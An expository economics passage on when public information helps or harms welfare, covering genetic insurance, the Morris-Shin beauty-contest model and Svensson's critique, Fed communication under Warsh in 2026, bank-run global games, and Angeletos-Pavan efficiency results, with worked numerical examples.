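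Patients, like the farmers, could also sign a contract before the news arrives. In 1994 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed that people buy "genetic insurance" before taking a test. The policy would pay out if the result was bad. Marginal Revolution's *Genetic Insurance* (2024) describes Helene Schernberg's extension of the idea. She argues that such a policy would be useful even to someone with complete and permanent health insurance. A woman who learns that she has a BRCA mutation, which carries a 55 to 72% lifetime risk of breast cancer, could use the money to do more while she is still healthy.

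The best evidence that the Hirshleifer effect can be large comes from health insurance priced on people's overall health rather than their genes. When policies last only a year, a healthy 25-year-old cannot insure against the higher premiums she will face if she falls ill at 40. Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015) estimated the cost of this risk in *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*. They used three years of data on one large company's employees to simulate a market in which everyone must buy a policy covering about 60% or about 90% of medical costs.

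When insurers had to charge everyone the same price, adverse selection left everybody with the 60% policy. Avoiding this would be worth $619 a year to a consumer. When insurers could set prices by health quartile, more people bought the 90% policy. But a 25-year-old with typical risk aversion and a steady income would pay $3,082 a year until age 65 to return to uniform prices. That is about half of average medical spending and five times the loss from adverse selection.

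These figures come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions. The loss is smaller for people whose income rises with age, because pricing by health gives them lower premiums when they are young and relatively poor. Bundorf, Levin and Mahoney (2012) found much smaller losses in an earlier study of employer insurance. Handel and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a cheap alternative plan that people in that study could always switch to. They also point to the study's two-year span, its young, healthy population, and its cap on premiums at twice the cost of covering a person of average health.

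## Why do people overreact to a public signal?

The forecast hurt the farmers because it prevented a trade they wanted to make. A public signal can also do harm when nobody has anything to insure, if people want to match what others do. They then rely on the signal more than its precision justifies, and its errors affect everyone at once. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) introduced the standard model of this effect.

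John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the most popular choice. A sensible entrant sets aside her own taste and tries to guess what the others will pick. Economists therefore call games of this kind *beauty contests*.

### The payoffs

Suppose a large number of investors each put a value on the same company. The state, θ, is the company's true value, and aᵢ is the valuation that investor i chooses. Her payoff is

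uᵢ = −(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄).

The first term penalises her for being wrong about the company. In the second, Lᵢ is the average squared distance between her valuation and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of Lᵢ over all investors. This term rewards her for being closer to the others than the average investor is, and penalises her for being further away. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on matching the others. Because each investor wants to raise her valuation when the others raise theirs, valuations are strategic complements.

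The matching term is zero-sum. Suppose there are three investors, two of whom value the company at 10 and one at 13. If we count each investor's distance from herself as zero, Lᵢ is 3 for the first two and 6 for the third, and L̄ is 4. Before multiplying by r, the term therefore adds 1 to the payoff of each of the first two and subtracts 2 from the third's. If all three chose the same valuation, the term would be 0 for each of them. Agreement by itself therefore doesn't benefit the group, and welfare depends only on how close the valuations are to the truth. Morris and Shin divide average payoffs by 1 − r, so that welfare is minus the average squared error. We can call this average squared error the *loss*.

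If the investors knew θ, they would all choose it as their valuation, which would maximize welfare. Any harm in the model therefore comes from how they use imperfect information.

### The equilibrium

Each investor sees a public bulletin, y, with precision α, and the result of her own research, xᵢ, with precision β. The errors are normal and independent, and before seeing the signals, investors consider every value of θ equally likely.

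1. The investor's best estimate of the company's value weights the two signals by their precision: Eᵢ(θ) = (αy + βxᵢ) / (α + β).
2. Her payoff is highest if she chooses aᵢ = (1 − r)Eᵢ(θ) + rEᵢ(ā), where ā is the average valuation.
3. Suppose the others each give a weight of κ to their own research and 1 − κ to the bulletin. Their research errors cancel out in a large crowd, so ā = κθ + (1 − κ)y. Her estimate of ā is therefore κEᵢ(θ) + (1 − κ)y.
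4. Putting this into step 2, the weight on her own research is (1 − r + rκ)β / (α + β). In equilibrium she does the same as everyone else, so this must equal κ, which gives κ = β(1 − r) / [α + β(1 − r)].

The equilibrium valuation is therefore

aᵢ = [αy + β(1 − r)xᵢ] / [α + β(1 − r)].

Morris and Shin prove that there is no other equilibrium. Investors act as if their own research were only 1 − r times as precise as it really is.

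Suppose r = 0.75, β = 1 and the bulletin has a precision of only 0.125. Its error variance is then 8, compared with 1 for each investor's research. An investor who cared only about accuracy would give the bulletin a weight of one ninth, but in equilibrium each investor gives it a weight of one third.

The extra weight builds up as each investor accounts for how the others respond to the bulletin. If everyone else ignored the bulletin, an investor would give it 11%. If everyone gave it 11%, the average valuation would move with the bulletin, so she would give it 18.5%. If everyone gave it 18.5%, she would give it 23.5%, and so on, until the weights settle at 33%.

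### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

One investor's reasoning also shows why people overreact. Suppose the bulletin values the company at 100, her own research values it at 109, and her best estimate from the two is 108. She doesn't know what the other investors found, but she knows that they have all seen the figure of 100, and she expects their research to average 108, her own best estimate. She therefore expects their average estimate to be about 107.1. By the same reasoning, her estimate of what they think the others think is about 106.3, and each further step takes her another ninth of the remaining way towards 100.

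After k such steps, the weight on her own research shrinks to [β / (α + β)]ᵏ⁺¹. Her equilibrium valuation is a weighted average of all the estimates in the chain, with weight 1 − r on her own, (1 − r)r on the next, (1 − r)r² on the one after that, and so on. In the example, this average is 106.

Investors overreact to the bulletin, even though each knows exactly how unreliable it is, because each also knows that it is the only information everyone has seen. Morris and Shin trace the problem to a failure of the *law of iterated expectations*. A person's forecast of her own later estimate should equal her present estimate, but her forecast of other people's average estimate may differ from it.

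The average squared error in equilibrium is

loss = [α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]².

In the example, the bulletin's error contributes (1/3)² × 8 = 0.89 and the investors' own errors contribute (2/3)² × 1 = 0.44, for a total loss of 1.33. The loss would be 1 without the bulletin and 0.89 if investors gave it its proper weight of one ninth. The bulletin contains useful information, and the harm comes entirely from investors giving it too much weight.

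An investor's average payoff is −0.25 if nobody has a bulletin and −0.33 if everyone has one and follows it. If she alone ignored it, her payoff would fall to −1.33, because her choice would often be far from everyone else's. If everyone else ignored it, she could raise her payoff from −0.25 to −0.14 by giving it a little weight. As in the fishing game, each person gains by using the information, but everyone is worse off when they all use it. Everyone in this model receives the bulletin, so there are no outsiders to gain or lose.

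### When more precision does harm

A more precise bulletin has smaller errors, but people also rely on it more. The table shows the result for r = 0.75 and β = 1.

| Precision of bulletin (α) | Weight justified by accuracy | Weight in equilibrium | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bulletin) | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 0.125 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 50% | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |
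| 2 | 67% | 89% | 0.41 |

Differentiating the loss shows that a small increase in α increases the loss if and only if α < (2r − 1)(1 − r)β. This can happen only if r is above one half, meaning that people care more about matching others than about being right. With the numbers in the table, the loss peaks at the threshold α = 0.5 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.125.

The bulletin must be more precise than that to be better than no bulletin. The loss is a quadratic function of the weight people give the bulletin, and it is lowest at the justified weight. By symmetry, giving the bulletin exactly twice its justified weight produces the same loss as ignoring it, and giving it more than that produces a larger loss. The bulletin therefore makes people worse off when α < (2r − 1)β. In the table, it breaks even at α = 0.5, where its weight is two thirds instead of the justified one third.

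Suppose a statistics office could raise the bulletin's precision to 0.4 but no further. Raising it from 0.125 to 0.4 would steadily reduce the loss, but the loss at 0.4 would still be 1.09, which is higher than if the office published nothing. Morris and Shin call the best policy "bang-bang": if precision costs nothing but has an upper limit, the office should publish either its most precise figure or none.

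More precise private research, by contrast, always lowers the loss in this model, but it also raises the precision a bulletin needs to be worth publishing. If β doubled to 2, that threshold would rise from 0.5 to 1. If investors had no research of their own, they would all adopt the bulletin's figure, the loss would be 1/α, and a more precise bulletin would always reduce it. Morris and Shin concluded that officials should be wary of publishing more when the private sector is already very well informed, unless what they publish is very precise.

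### Svensson's objection

Many readers took the paper as a case against openness at central banks. *The Economist* covered it in 2004 under the headline "It's not always good to talk". In a comment with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2006) accepted the model and its formulas but argued that they support the opposite conclusion.

His argument starts from the threshold for harm, (2r − 1)(1 − r)β. The factor multiplying β is zero at r = ½ and r = 1, and largest halfway between, at r = ¾, where it equals ½ × ¼ = ⅛. Extra public precision can therefore do harm only if each person's private signal is more than eight times as precise as the public one. Other values of r require an even more precise private signal, for example more than 10⅔ times as precise if r is ⅝ or ⅞. The table above therefore shows the case in which extra precision does harm over the widest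 range.

Svensson thought such a gap very unlikely. Central banks spend far more on collecting and analysing economic data than any one private forecaster, and he cited a 2000 study by Christina and David Romer, who found that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones. He regarded equal precision as a conservative assumption. In the table, equal precision gives a loss of 0.68 with the bulletin and 1 without it.

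He also showed that a public signal is worse than none only if α is below (2r − 1)β. Since r is less than 1, a harmful public signal must be less precise than the private one. This follows from the doubling rule, because when the two signals are equally precise, the bulletin's justified weight is one half, and nobody can give it more than twice that.

Newspapers, share prices and official statistics already provide some public information, so having none is not a real option. In the example, if the existing public information has a precision of at least 0.125, every further improvement lowers the loss.

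### The reply

In *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply in the same journal issue, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted Svensson's conclusions. They thought his comparison with no signal at all was the more relevant one for an official deciding whether to publish something, and pointed out that a public signal may have to be quite precise to be worth having if people care a great deal about matching one another. If r = 0.95, for example, it has to be at least 90% as precise as a private signal. They said that whether a given announcement is precise enough is an empirical question with different answers in different settings.

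They then questioned an assumption that Svensson shared with the original paper, that everyone's errors are independent. A central bank tries to influence markets, but it also watches them to learn how the economy is doing. The more it shapes what investors believe, the more it will "see merely its own reflection" in their behaviour. If a mistaken conventional wisdom has taken hold, the bank and the public may well be making the same error.

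The example has two people and r = 0.5. Each person's private signal contains a shared error and an individual error, with a total variance of 0.5. The central bank has two sources, one affected by the shared error and one independent of it. In one version, each source has an error variance of 1, and the bank can publish either the average of the two, with an error variance of 0.5, or only the independent source.

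| What the bank publishes | Error variance of the announcement | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.5 |
| The average of its two sources | 0.5 | 0.389 |
| Only the independent source | 1 | 0.347 |

The less precise announcement is better because it contains information that people's own signals don't. But either announcement is better than silence, so the example supports choosing carefully what to publish rather than publishing less.

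The result also depends on how strongly the shared error affects the bank's first source. Svensson suggested that the bank might obtain this source by averaging many private signals, which would halve the shared error in it. The loss from publishing the bank's best estimate would then fall to 0.2, compared with 0.347 from publishing only the independent source. Morris and colleagues replied that the right value for the shared error's effect was open to debate and called for more systematic work.

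Svensson was therefore right about the size of the effect. If errors are independent and a central bank knows at least as much as a typical investor, its announcements raise welfare in this model. But the mechanism that Morris and Shin identified still operates, because people give the public signal too much weight whenever r is above zero, even when the signal helps them. With equally precise signals and r = 0.75, the loss is 0.68, but it would be 0.5 if people weighted the signals correctly. The reply adds that when people's errors are related, precision alone is not enough to rank two announcements.

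Changing other parts of the model can strengthen or weaken the case for public information. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, let the central bank act on the economy directly as well as make announcements. They found that this strengthens Morris and Shin's conclusion considerably, because a bank that can offset a shock itself has less need for the public to know about it. Other researchers have changed what people gain from coordinating, or made private information costly to acquire, and some of these changes make public information more valuable.

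### Central banks in practice

A central bank directly controls little more than the interest rate on overnight loans. It influences mortgages, long-term bonds and share prices mainly through what people expect it to do next, so the economist Alan Blinder and others argued that it should explain itself clearly. Morris and Shin replied that an announcement powerful enough to coordinate people's expectations can also lead them all to make the same mistake.

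Most of the practical examples involve official statistics. Australia switched from monthly to quarterly reports of its trade balance because officials thought that errors in the monthly figures were making financial markets too volatile. In Britain, commentators blamed faulty earnings data for unnecessarily tight credit in 1998. In Japan, officials debated whether to publish preliminary figures for national output. Each case involved a choice between publishing less reliable figures early and waiting for better ones.

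The question came up again in June 2026, when Kevin Warsh gave his first press conference as chair of the US Federal Reserve. *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that the Fed's statement on interest rates shrank from 341 words in April to 132, and that Warsh dropped *forward guidance*, the hints the Fed used to give about its next moves. Warsh thinks markets have come to depend too much on such hints. He also set up a task force to review the Fed's statements, forecasts, speeches and press conferences, according to American Banker's *Talk less, smile more*. Don Kohn, a former Fed vice chair, told the magazine that the Fed can be too clear and lock itself into a course of action.

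Warsh's main argument is closer to the 2006 reply than to the original model. Stay-At-Home Macro's *Will the Shadow Fed Chair Please Stand Up?* explains that he regards market prices as the most important signal the Fed has, and believes the Fed loses it when markets are only "reflecting back what we've said". The 2002 model can't capture this, because the publisher of its bulletin learns nothing from what investors do. The model also gives little support for hiding the Fed's intentions. Morris and Shin noted that central bankers know their own plans very well, so announcing them should bring beliefs closer to the truth. They were more worried about statements on matters that central bankers may judge no better than anyone else, such as the right level of share prices.

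Money and Banking, an economics blog critical of the new policy, makes a related distinction between how much a central bank discloses and how well people understand its *reaction function*, or how it responds to economic news. If investors understand the reaction function, financial conditions adjust to a shock before the Fed acts. Extra material that is only noise can make the reaction function harder to understand. Ambler, another critic, wants the Fed to publish more detail. In *An Unwise First Step From the New Chair of the Fed*, he cites research by Norway's central bank which found that publishing its planned interest rates made markets less volatile.

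On the day of Warsh's press conference, the S&P 500 share index fell by 1.2% and the interest rate on ten-year government bonds rose from 4.43% to 4.49%, though it fell back the next day. One day's trading can't show whether the Fed is better off saying less. George Pearkes, an analyst interviewed by Rugaber, expected mortgage rates to end up perhaps a quarter of a percentage point higher than they otherwise would. By August, Fortune (2026) described Wall Street as willing to tolerate less communication from the Fed, but not silence.

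### Measuring the precisions

To apply the model to a real announcement, we would need to know α, β and r. *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) gives some indirect evidence about the first two, using a quarterly survey of about 40 US forecasters. The survey form prints the latest official figures beside the spaces for the forecasts, so every forecaster has seen at least these public signals. The paper separates each change in a forecast into a response to those figures, the influence of the forecaster's earlier view, and a remainder that seems to reflect mostly private information.

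Forecasters reacted too little to the public figures for most of the 14 economic variables, and too much to the rest of their information for nearly all 14. Adam and colleagues estimate that forecasters underestimate the standard deviation of the noise in their private information by a factor of two to five, so they overestimate its precision (the inverse of the variance) by a factor of 4 to 25.

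This bias works against the overreaction in Morris and Shin's model. In the investor example with r = 0.75, people treat their own research as if it were a quarter as precise as it is. If they also all believed it to be four times as precise as it is, and expected one another to do so, the two errors would cancel and the bulletin would get its justified weight. The loss would fall from 1.33 to 0.89. If they instead believed their research to be 25 times as precise as it is, they would give the bulletin a weight of about 2% and underreact to it.

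The survey does not give a value for α/β, however. In the model that Adam and colleagues estimate, the public signal is about the previous quarter and the private signal is about the current one, so the two noise levels aren't directly comparable. Forecasters may also not report what they think. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, argue that forecasters exaggerate their differences to stand out, and find no such bias in forecasts made without that incentive. They warn that treating survey answers as forecasters' true beliefs leads researchers to overestimate how precise forecasters' information is. Investors who profit from being close to the crowd would have the opposite incentive.

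Morris and Shin also assume that everyone interprets the public signal the same way. Ahn and Farmer (2025), in *Disagreement About the Term Structure of Inflation Expectations*, found that forecasters respond differently to the same public news about inflation. These differences matter little in normal times, when forecasters disagree mostly because of private information and long-held beliefs, but they become the main source of disagreement during downturns and periods of high uncertainty. A central bank's announcement may therefore be least able to coordinate beliefs when the economy is in trouble.

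## Can a public signal set off a run?

In the beauty contest, a public signal does harm through its errors, but even an error-free signal can do harm if people's choices determine the outcome they are worried about. Bank runs are the classic case. A bank lends out most of its depositors' money, so even a sound bank fails if enough of them withdraw at once, and each depositor wants to withdraw if enough others do.

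### Calm and panic from the same facts

Suppose a depositor can withdraw now, which costs her 1 in lost interest, or wait, which costs nothing if the bank survives and 2 if it fails. (For simplicity, anyone who withdraws gets the whole deposit back.) She should withdraw if she thinks the bank is more likely than not to fail. The state, θ, is the bank's strength, measured as the smallest share of depositors whose withdrawals would bring it down. A bank with θ = 0.4 fails if 40% or more withdraw. If θ is zero or less, the bank fails even if nobody withdraws, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everybody does.

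If everyone knows θ and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria. If all the depositors wait, the bank survives and nobody loses anything. If they all withdraw, the bank fails and each loses 1, but a depositor who waited alone would lose 2. Withdrawals are strategic complements, and the facts about the bank don't determine which equilibrium occurs.

Economists use the same model for attacks on a pegged currency, one whose exchange rate the government has fixed. The government can't hold the peg if too many speculators sell. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, call a currency in the middle range "ripe for attack". They note that, by most accounts, Europe's system of linked exchange rates was ripe for attack for at least two years before the crises of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own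 crisis. A theory with two equilibria can't explain why the attacks came when they did.

### Why private signals leave only one outcome

They solved this by assuming that each speculator sees the state with a small private error. Only one equilibrium then remains, in which the peg always falls if the state is below a threshold and always survives if it is above. Angeletos (2004), in *Morris-Shin and Global Games*, sets out a textbook version with normal errors that also applies to the bank. Suppose depositors initially consider every value of θ equally likely, and each then gets a private signal with a precision of 4.

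1. A depositor whose signal is below 0 thinks the bank will probably fail even if nobody else withdraws, so she withdraws whatever she expects the others to do.
2. If everyone with a signal below 0 withdraws, banks with a strength of up to 0.28 fail. Depositors with signals below 0.28 therefore withdraw too.
3. Their withdrawals bring down banks with a strength of up to 0.40, so depositors with signals below 0.40 withdraw. The next step takes the cutoff to 0.46, and further steps take it towards 0.5.
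4. The same reasoning works from the other end. A depositor whose signal is above 1 waits even if everyone else withdraws. Knowing this, depositors with signals above 0.72 wait, then those above 0.60, then those above 0.54, and so on down towards 0.5.

The two chains meet at 0.5. In the only equilibrium, depositors withdraw if their signals are below 0.5, and the bank fails if its strength is 0.5 or less.

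More precise private signals would not change this threshold. A depositor whose signal is exactly at the threshold can't tell whether she is more or less optimistic than the others, so she considers every share of withdrawals between 0 and 100% equally likely. She therefore thinks a bank at the threshold strength θ* would fail with probability 1 − θ*. She is indifferent when this probability equals the cost of withdrawing divided by the loss it avoids if the bank fails. That ratio is 0.5 here, so θ* is 0.5. If withdrawing cost 1.5 instead of 1, θ* would fall to 0.25. Because there is a single threshold, we can predict the effect of a policy such as a tax on currency trades.

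### What a public report changes

Now suppose a regulator publishes an estimate, z, of the bank's strength. Write αz for the precision of this report, αx for the precision of the private signals, c for the cost of withdrawing and b for the loss it avoids if the bank fails. The threshold θ* then solves

(αz / √αx)(z − θ*) + Φ⁻¹(θ*) = √(1 + αz/αx) × Φ⁻¹(1 − c/b),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. In the example c/b is ½, which makes the right-hand side zero.

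As θ* rises, the first term on the left falls at a rate of αz/√αx, while the second rises at a rate that is never less than √(2π), or about 2.51. If the first term can fall faster than the second rises, the equation has several solutions for some reports. There is therefore only one equilibrium, whatever the report says, if and only if

αz / √αx ≤ √(2π).

With a private precision of 4, whose square root is 2, the limit on public precision is about 5. Suppose the report has a precision of 10 and puts the bank's strength at 0.5. The equation has solutions at about 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. At the lowest, where depositors are calmest, the bank survives unless it is almost certain to fail anyway. At the highest, where they are most panicky, it fails unless it could withstand withdrawals by nearly everyone. The middle solution is unstable, because slightly more nervous depositors would drift towards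 panic. A report below about 0.36 or above about 0.64 would still leave only one equilibrium.

The report makes panic possible because it lets each depositor predict fairly well what the others will do. Each knows that all the others have read the same figure and give it a weight of 10/14, or 71%, in judging the bank. A depositor who expects a run will withdraw even if her private signal is mildly reassuring.

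More precise private signals work against this by making people harder to predict, but the limit on public precision rises only with the square root of private precision. If private signals became 100 times as precise, the limit would rise only tenfold. At a private precision of 400, a public report with a precision of 51 is over the limit, though it is only about an eighth as precise as each depositor's private signal. In *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, Hellwig (2002) found that as both kinds of signal approach perfect precision, all the equilibria of the game with known facts return if the variance of the public signal shrinks faster than the square root of the variance of the private ones.

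This danger differs from overreaction. A perfect public signal would do no harm in the beauty contest of Morris and Shin, which always has a single equilibrium, but in the bank model a perfect public report makes panic possible for every bank with a strength between 0 and 1. Svensson's defence of openness, that central banks know at least as much as private forecasters, does not hold for runs, because high public precision brings back the panic equilibrium.

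### Who gains and who loses

The extra equilibria may be better or worse than the one they replace. If depositors have nearly perfect private signals and no report, a bank with a strength of 0.4 fails and one with a strength of 0.6 survives. If a report then makes both strengths common knowledge, the first bank could survive if its depositors stay calm, and the second could fail if its depositors panic. The theory doesn't predict whether depositors will stay calm or panic.

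The effect of a public signal on welfare also depends on whose welfare is counted. A run costs every depositor 1, so the people who receive the signal lose. Speculators attacking a currency peg can face the same incentives but gain from acting on them. If selling the currency costs 1 and earns 2 when the peg breaks, a successful attack leaves each speculator 1 better off, and the losses fall on the government and anyone who relied on the peg.

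Even with a single equilibrium, a more precise report can move the threshold in either direction. Metz (2003), in *Private and Public Information in Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises*, found that more precise public information makes a crisis less likely when the economy is strong and more likely when it is weak. The table shows the same effect in the bank example, with private precision set to 4.

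| Precision of report | Strength below which the bank fails, after a good report (0.7) | Strength below which the bank fails, after a bad report (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no report) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

A bank with a strength of 0.6 would survive with no report, but a bad report with a precision of 2 would make it fail. When a report is more precise, a depositor trusts it more and knows that the others do too. More precise private information mostly weakens the report's effect, as Metz also found, because depositors rely less on the report. If private precision rose from 4 to 16, the thresholds for a report with a precision of 2 would move closer together, from 0.37 and 0.63 to 0.45 and 0.55.

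Without a public report, the precision of private signals makes no difference in this example, but only because the gains and losses are fixed. Iachan and Nenov (2014), in *Information Quality and Crises in Regime-Change Games*, let them vary with the state of the economy. When a currency peg breaks, speculators earn more the weaker the economy is, but they always lose the same amount if the attack fails. Vague signals encourage them to attack because they make extreme states seem more likely, and a very weak economy would raise their gain while a very strong one wouldn't raise their loss.

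Depositors are in the reverse position to speculators attacking a currency peg. If the bank survives, those who wait earn more the stronger it is, but if it fails, they lose the same amount however weak it was. Vague information therefore encourages them to wait. More precise private information should make currency pegs steadier and bank runs more likely.

Better private information can also raise or lower welfare. Iachan and Nenov point out that it helps people match their choices more closely to the state, which is a direct gain. But a shift in the threshold can add to this gain or offset it, because each depositor ignores the harm her withdrawal does to the others.

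People may also be unsure of the quality of a piece of news. According to *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023), this uncertainty leads more of them to choose the action with a constant payoff. A lender deciding whether to renew a loan gets that payoff by refusing, and a speculator gets it by not attacking the currency. News of uncertain quality can therefore trigger a debt crisis, while a currency crisis is more likely to follow news whose quality is clear.

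### When prices are the public signal

Market prices can give people shared information even if nobody publishes a report. In Argentina, bank deposits and the forward exchange rate of the peso deteriorated steadily through 2001, and the news media reported both widely. The crisis that followed brought a devaluation, a default on government debt and a suspension of bank payments. *Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2004) uses this example to argue that economists should not treat public information as fixed from outside the model.

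In their main model, people trade a financial asset before deciding whether to attack, and the asset's value depends on the state. People with more precise private signals trade more aggressively on them, so the price follows the state more closely. The price's precision as a public signal is proportional to the square of private precision. Suppose both precisions are 4, so the price's precision is below the limit of 5 and there is a single equilibrium. If private precision doubles to 8, the price's precision quadruples to 16, but the limit rises only to 7.1. Better private information therefore leads to several equilibria here, although it guarantees a single one when the public signal's precision is fixed.

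This reversal depends on cautious traders, who make the price more informative by buying or selling more when they are surer of an asset's value. If traders didn't mind risk and only transaction costs limited their purchases, the price would gain precision more slowly, and very precise private signals would again leave one equilibrium. Angeletos and Werning also consider an asset whose value depends on the size of the attack. Its price can have several equilibria, since a low price leads people to expect a large attack, and a large attack justifies the low price. They get similar results without a market if people see a noisy public signal of what others are doing, such as a queue outside a bank.

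### Should regulators reveal which banks are weak?

A regulator who publishes facts about individual banks affects which of them creditors run on. Suppose creditors run on any bank whose expected strength is below 0.5. In normal times, half of all banks have a strength of 0.8 and half have 0.4. If creditors can't tell them apart, they expect every bank to have a strength of 0.6 and run on none. Identifying the weak banks would set off runs on half the system. In a crisis, the strengths fall to 0.7 and 0.1, which average 0.4. Creditors would then run on every bank if the regulator disclosed nothing, so disclosure saves the strong half. The same pattern appears in Goldstein and Leitner's stress-test model, where banks risk losing insurance rather than facing a run.

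Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta (2015), in *Transparency in the Financial System*, study this problem for banks that rely on short-term loans they must keep renewing. They too find that disclosing facts about individual banks stabilizes the system in a crisis but destabilizes it in normal times, so the regulator should disclose more in a crisis. But creditors who understand this policy will treat disclosure as a sign that a crisis has begun. When a crisis does begin, the regulator is tempted to stay silent so that creditors think times are normal.

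The result can be too much secrecy. *Transparency in the financial system* (Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that the regulator may have to commit to one level of transparency in advance, trading off how often crises happen against how large they are.

Rescue measures can reveal information in the same way. Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, considers a policymaker who can act early to make an attack less attractive. Acting early also hints at what the policymaker knows. If private information is fairly imprecise, this signalling helps a policymaker in a strong position and hurts one in a weak position.

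These theories are hard to test against actual disclosures. If regulators publish more in bad times, as Bouvard and colleagues recommend, disclosures will coincide with runs even when they prevent worse ones. Records of past crises are also inconclusive. Angeletos and Werning cite a 1999 study by Kaminsky that found that observable economic conditions affect the likelihood of a crisis but leave much of the variation unexplained. Self-fulfilling panic could account for the rest, but so could weaknesses that investors saw and researchers didn't measure.

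## What decides whether more public information helps or harms?

Public information can help even when actions are strategic complements, as they are for investors in the beauty contest and depositors in a shaky bank, who want to do what others do. In some games, people respond to signals exactly as Morris and Shin's investors do, yet a public signal always helps them. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, worked out what separates the harmful cases from the harmless ones in games with a single equilibrium.

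### How much people coordinate, and how much they should

In Angeletos and Pavan's model, each of many people chooses a number, such as a price or an amount to invest. As in the beauty contest, each person does best by putting weight r on her estimate of everyone else's average choice and weight 1 − r on her estimate of what everyone would choose if they all knew the state. The weight r, called the *equilibrium degree of coordination*, is positive for strategic complements and negative for strategic substitutes.

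Now suppose people could agree in advance on the best rule for using their signals, but still couldn't tell one another what they had seen. The best rule has the same form, with a different weight, r*, which is the *socially optimal degree of coordination*. It depends on the costs of two kinds of error. Errors in a public signal push everyone's choice the same way, which causes *volatility*. Errors in private signals push people's choices apart, which causes *dispersion*. Then

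r* = 1 − (social cost of a unit of volatility) / (social cost of a unit of dispersion).

If dispersion is the more expensive of the two, people should lean towards the public signal, because it keeps them together.

For the earlier investors with r = 0.75 and a bulletin with an error variance of 8, the loss of 1.33 consists of 0.89 from volatility and 0.44 from dispersion. Without the bulletin, their loss of 1 comes entirely from dispersion. If we scale the loss so that each unit of dispersion adds 1, it equals (1 − r*) × volatility + dispersion.

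| Optimal coordination (r*) | Example | Loss without bulletin | Loss with bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beauty contest | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.75 | Private and social motives agree | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | Firms setting prices | 1 | 0.49 |

People have the same signals and make the same choices in all three rows. Only the social cost of their errors differs. The bulletin does harm if r* is below 0.375. In the beauty contest, r* is zero because the matching term only moves payoffs from one investor to another.

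In the middle row, more precise information of either kind always helps, by a version of Ann's copying trick. People already use their signals as a benevolent planner would want, and a planner with better signals could always add noise to recreate the old ones.

When r and r* differ, one kind of information can do harm. Suppose people would make the socially best choice if they all knew the state. Public information then cannot hurt if r is between 0 and r*, so when actions are strategic complements, it can hurt only if people coordinate more than they should. Private information cannot hurt if r is negative and r* is at least as negative.

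### Firms that set prices

The last row of the table resembles the economy in Hellwig's *Heterogeneous Information and the Welfare Effects of Public Information Disclosures* (2005). Many firms make slightly different products and have to set prices before they know the money supply. Each firm has a private signal of the money supply and hears a public announcement about it. Because each wants to keep its price close to the others', firms overreact to the announcement, and errors in the announcement can make output more volatile.

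But firms that rely on private signals charge different prices only because they have made different mistakes. Buyers then switch to products that are cheap by accident, and the economy produces the wrong mix of goods. Hellwig proved that the gain from bringing prices together always exceeds any loss from extra volatility, so a more precise announcement always raises welfare. Firms should rely on the announcement even more than they do, because a firm that follows its private signal makes the average price and the demand for other firms' products harder to predict, and it has no reason to take that harm into account.

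More precise private information can lower welfare in Hellwig's model, because it can spread prices further apart. The table's last row shows how this can happen. If people had only the bulletin, they would all make the same choice, and the loss would be 0.05 × 8 = 0.40. Adding private signals with a precision of 1 raises the loss to 0.49. The signals would need a precision above 1.5 to bring the loss below 0.40.

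Investment can work in a similar way when each investor's return rises as others invest, as may happen in a new industry. Angeletos and Pavan find that r* is twice r because investors ignore the benefit they bring to others. Public information makes total investment more volatile here too, but it always raises welfare.

### Producers who share a market

With strategic substitutes, whether more public information helps or harms can depend on whose welfare we count. Suppose many small producers decide how much to make before they know the strength of demand, θ. Making k units costs k², and the price is 2(θ − K), where K is average output. Each producer wants to make less if others make more, and r is −1. If we count both producers and buyers, r* is also −1, so better information always raises welfare. If we count only profits, r* is −2.

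The table assumes that θ has a variance of 2 and that each producer's private signal has a precision of 1. It leaves out amounts that don't depend on information.

| Precision of public report | Producers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no report) | 0.480 | 0.320 | 0.800 |
| 1.5 | 0.469 | 0.406 | 0.875 |
| Perfect | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

A producer who alone learns that demand is strong can expand while the price stays high. If all producers read the same moderately precise report, they expand together and the price falls. The report hurts the producers and helps the buyers, who gain more than the producers lose. Angeletos and Pavan find that better shared information always raises total profits when firms compete by setting prices rather than quantities.

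In an earlier version of their paper, *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information* (2005), Angeletos and Pavan conclude that in markets like this one, welfare falls as producers' errors become more alike, if each producer's forecast stays equally good. A central bank might then do better with a vague statement that people interpret differently than with a clear one that leaves each of them no better informed.

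### News about a distortion

In the cases so far, people would make the right choices if they all knew the state. When people would choose wrongly even with that knowledge, any information, public or private, can do harm by moving them closer to the wrong choice.

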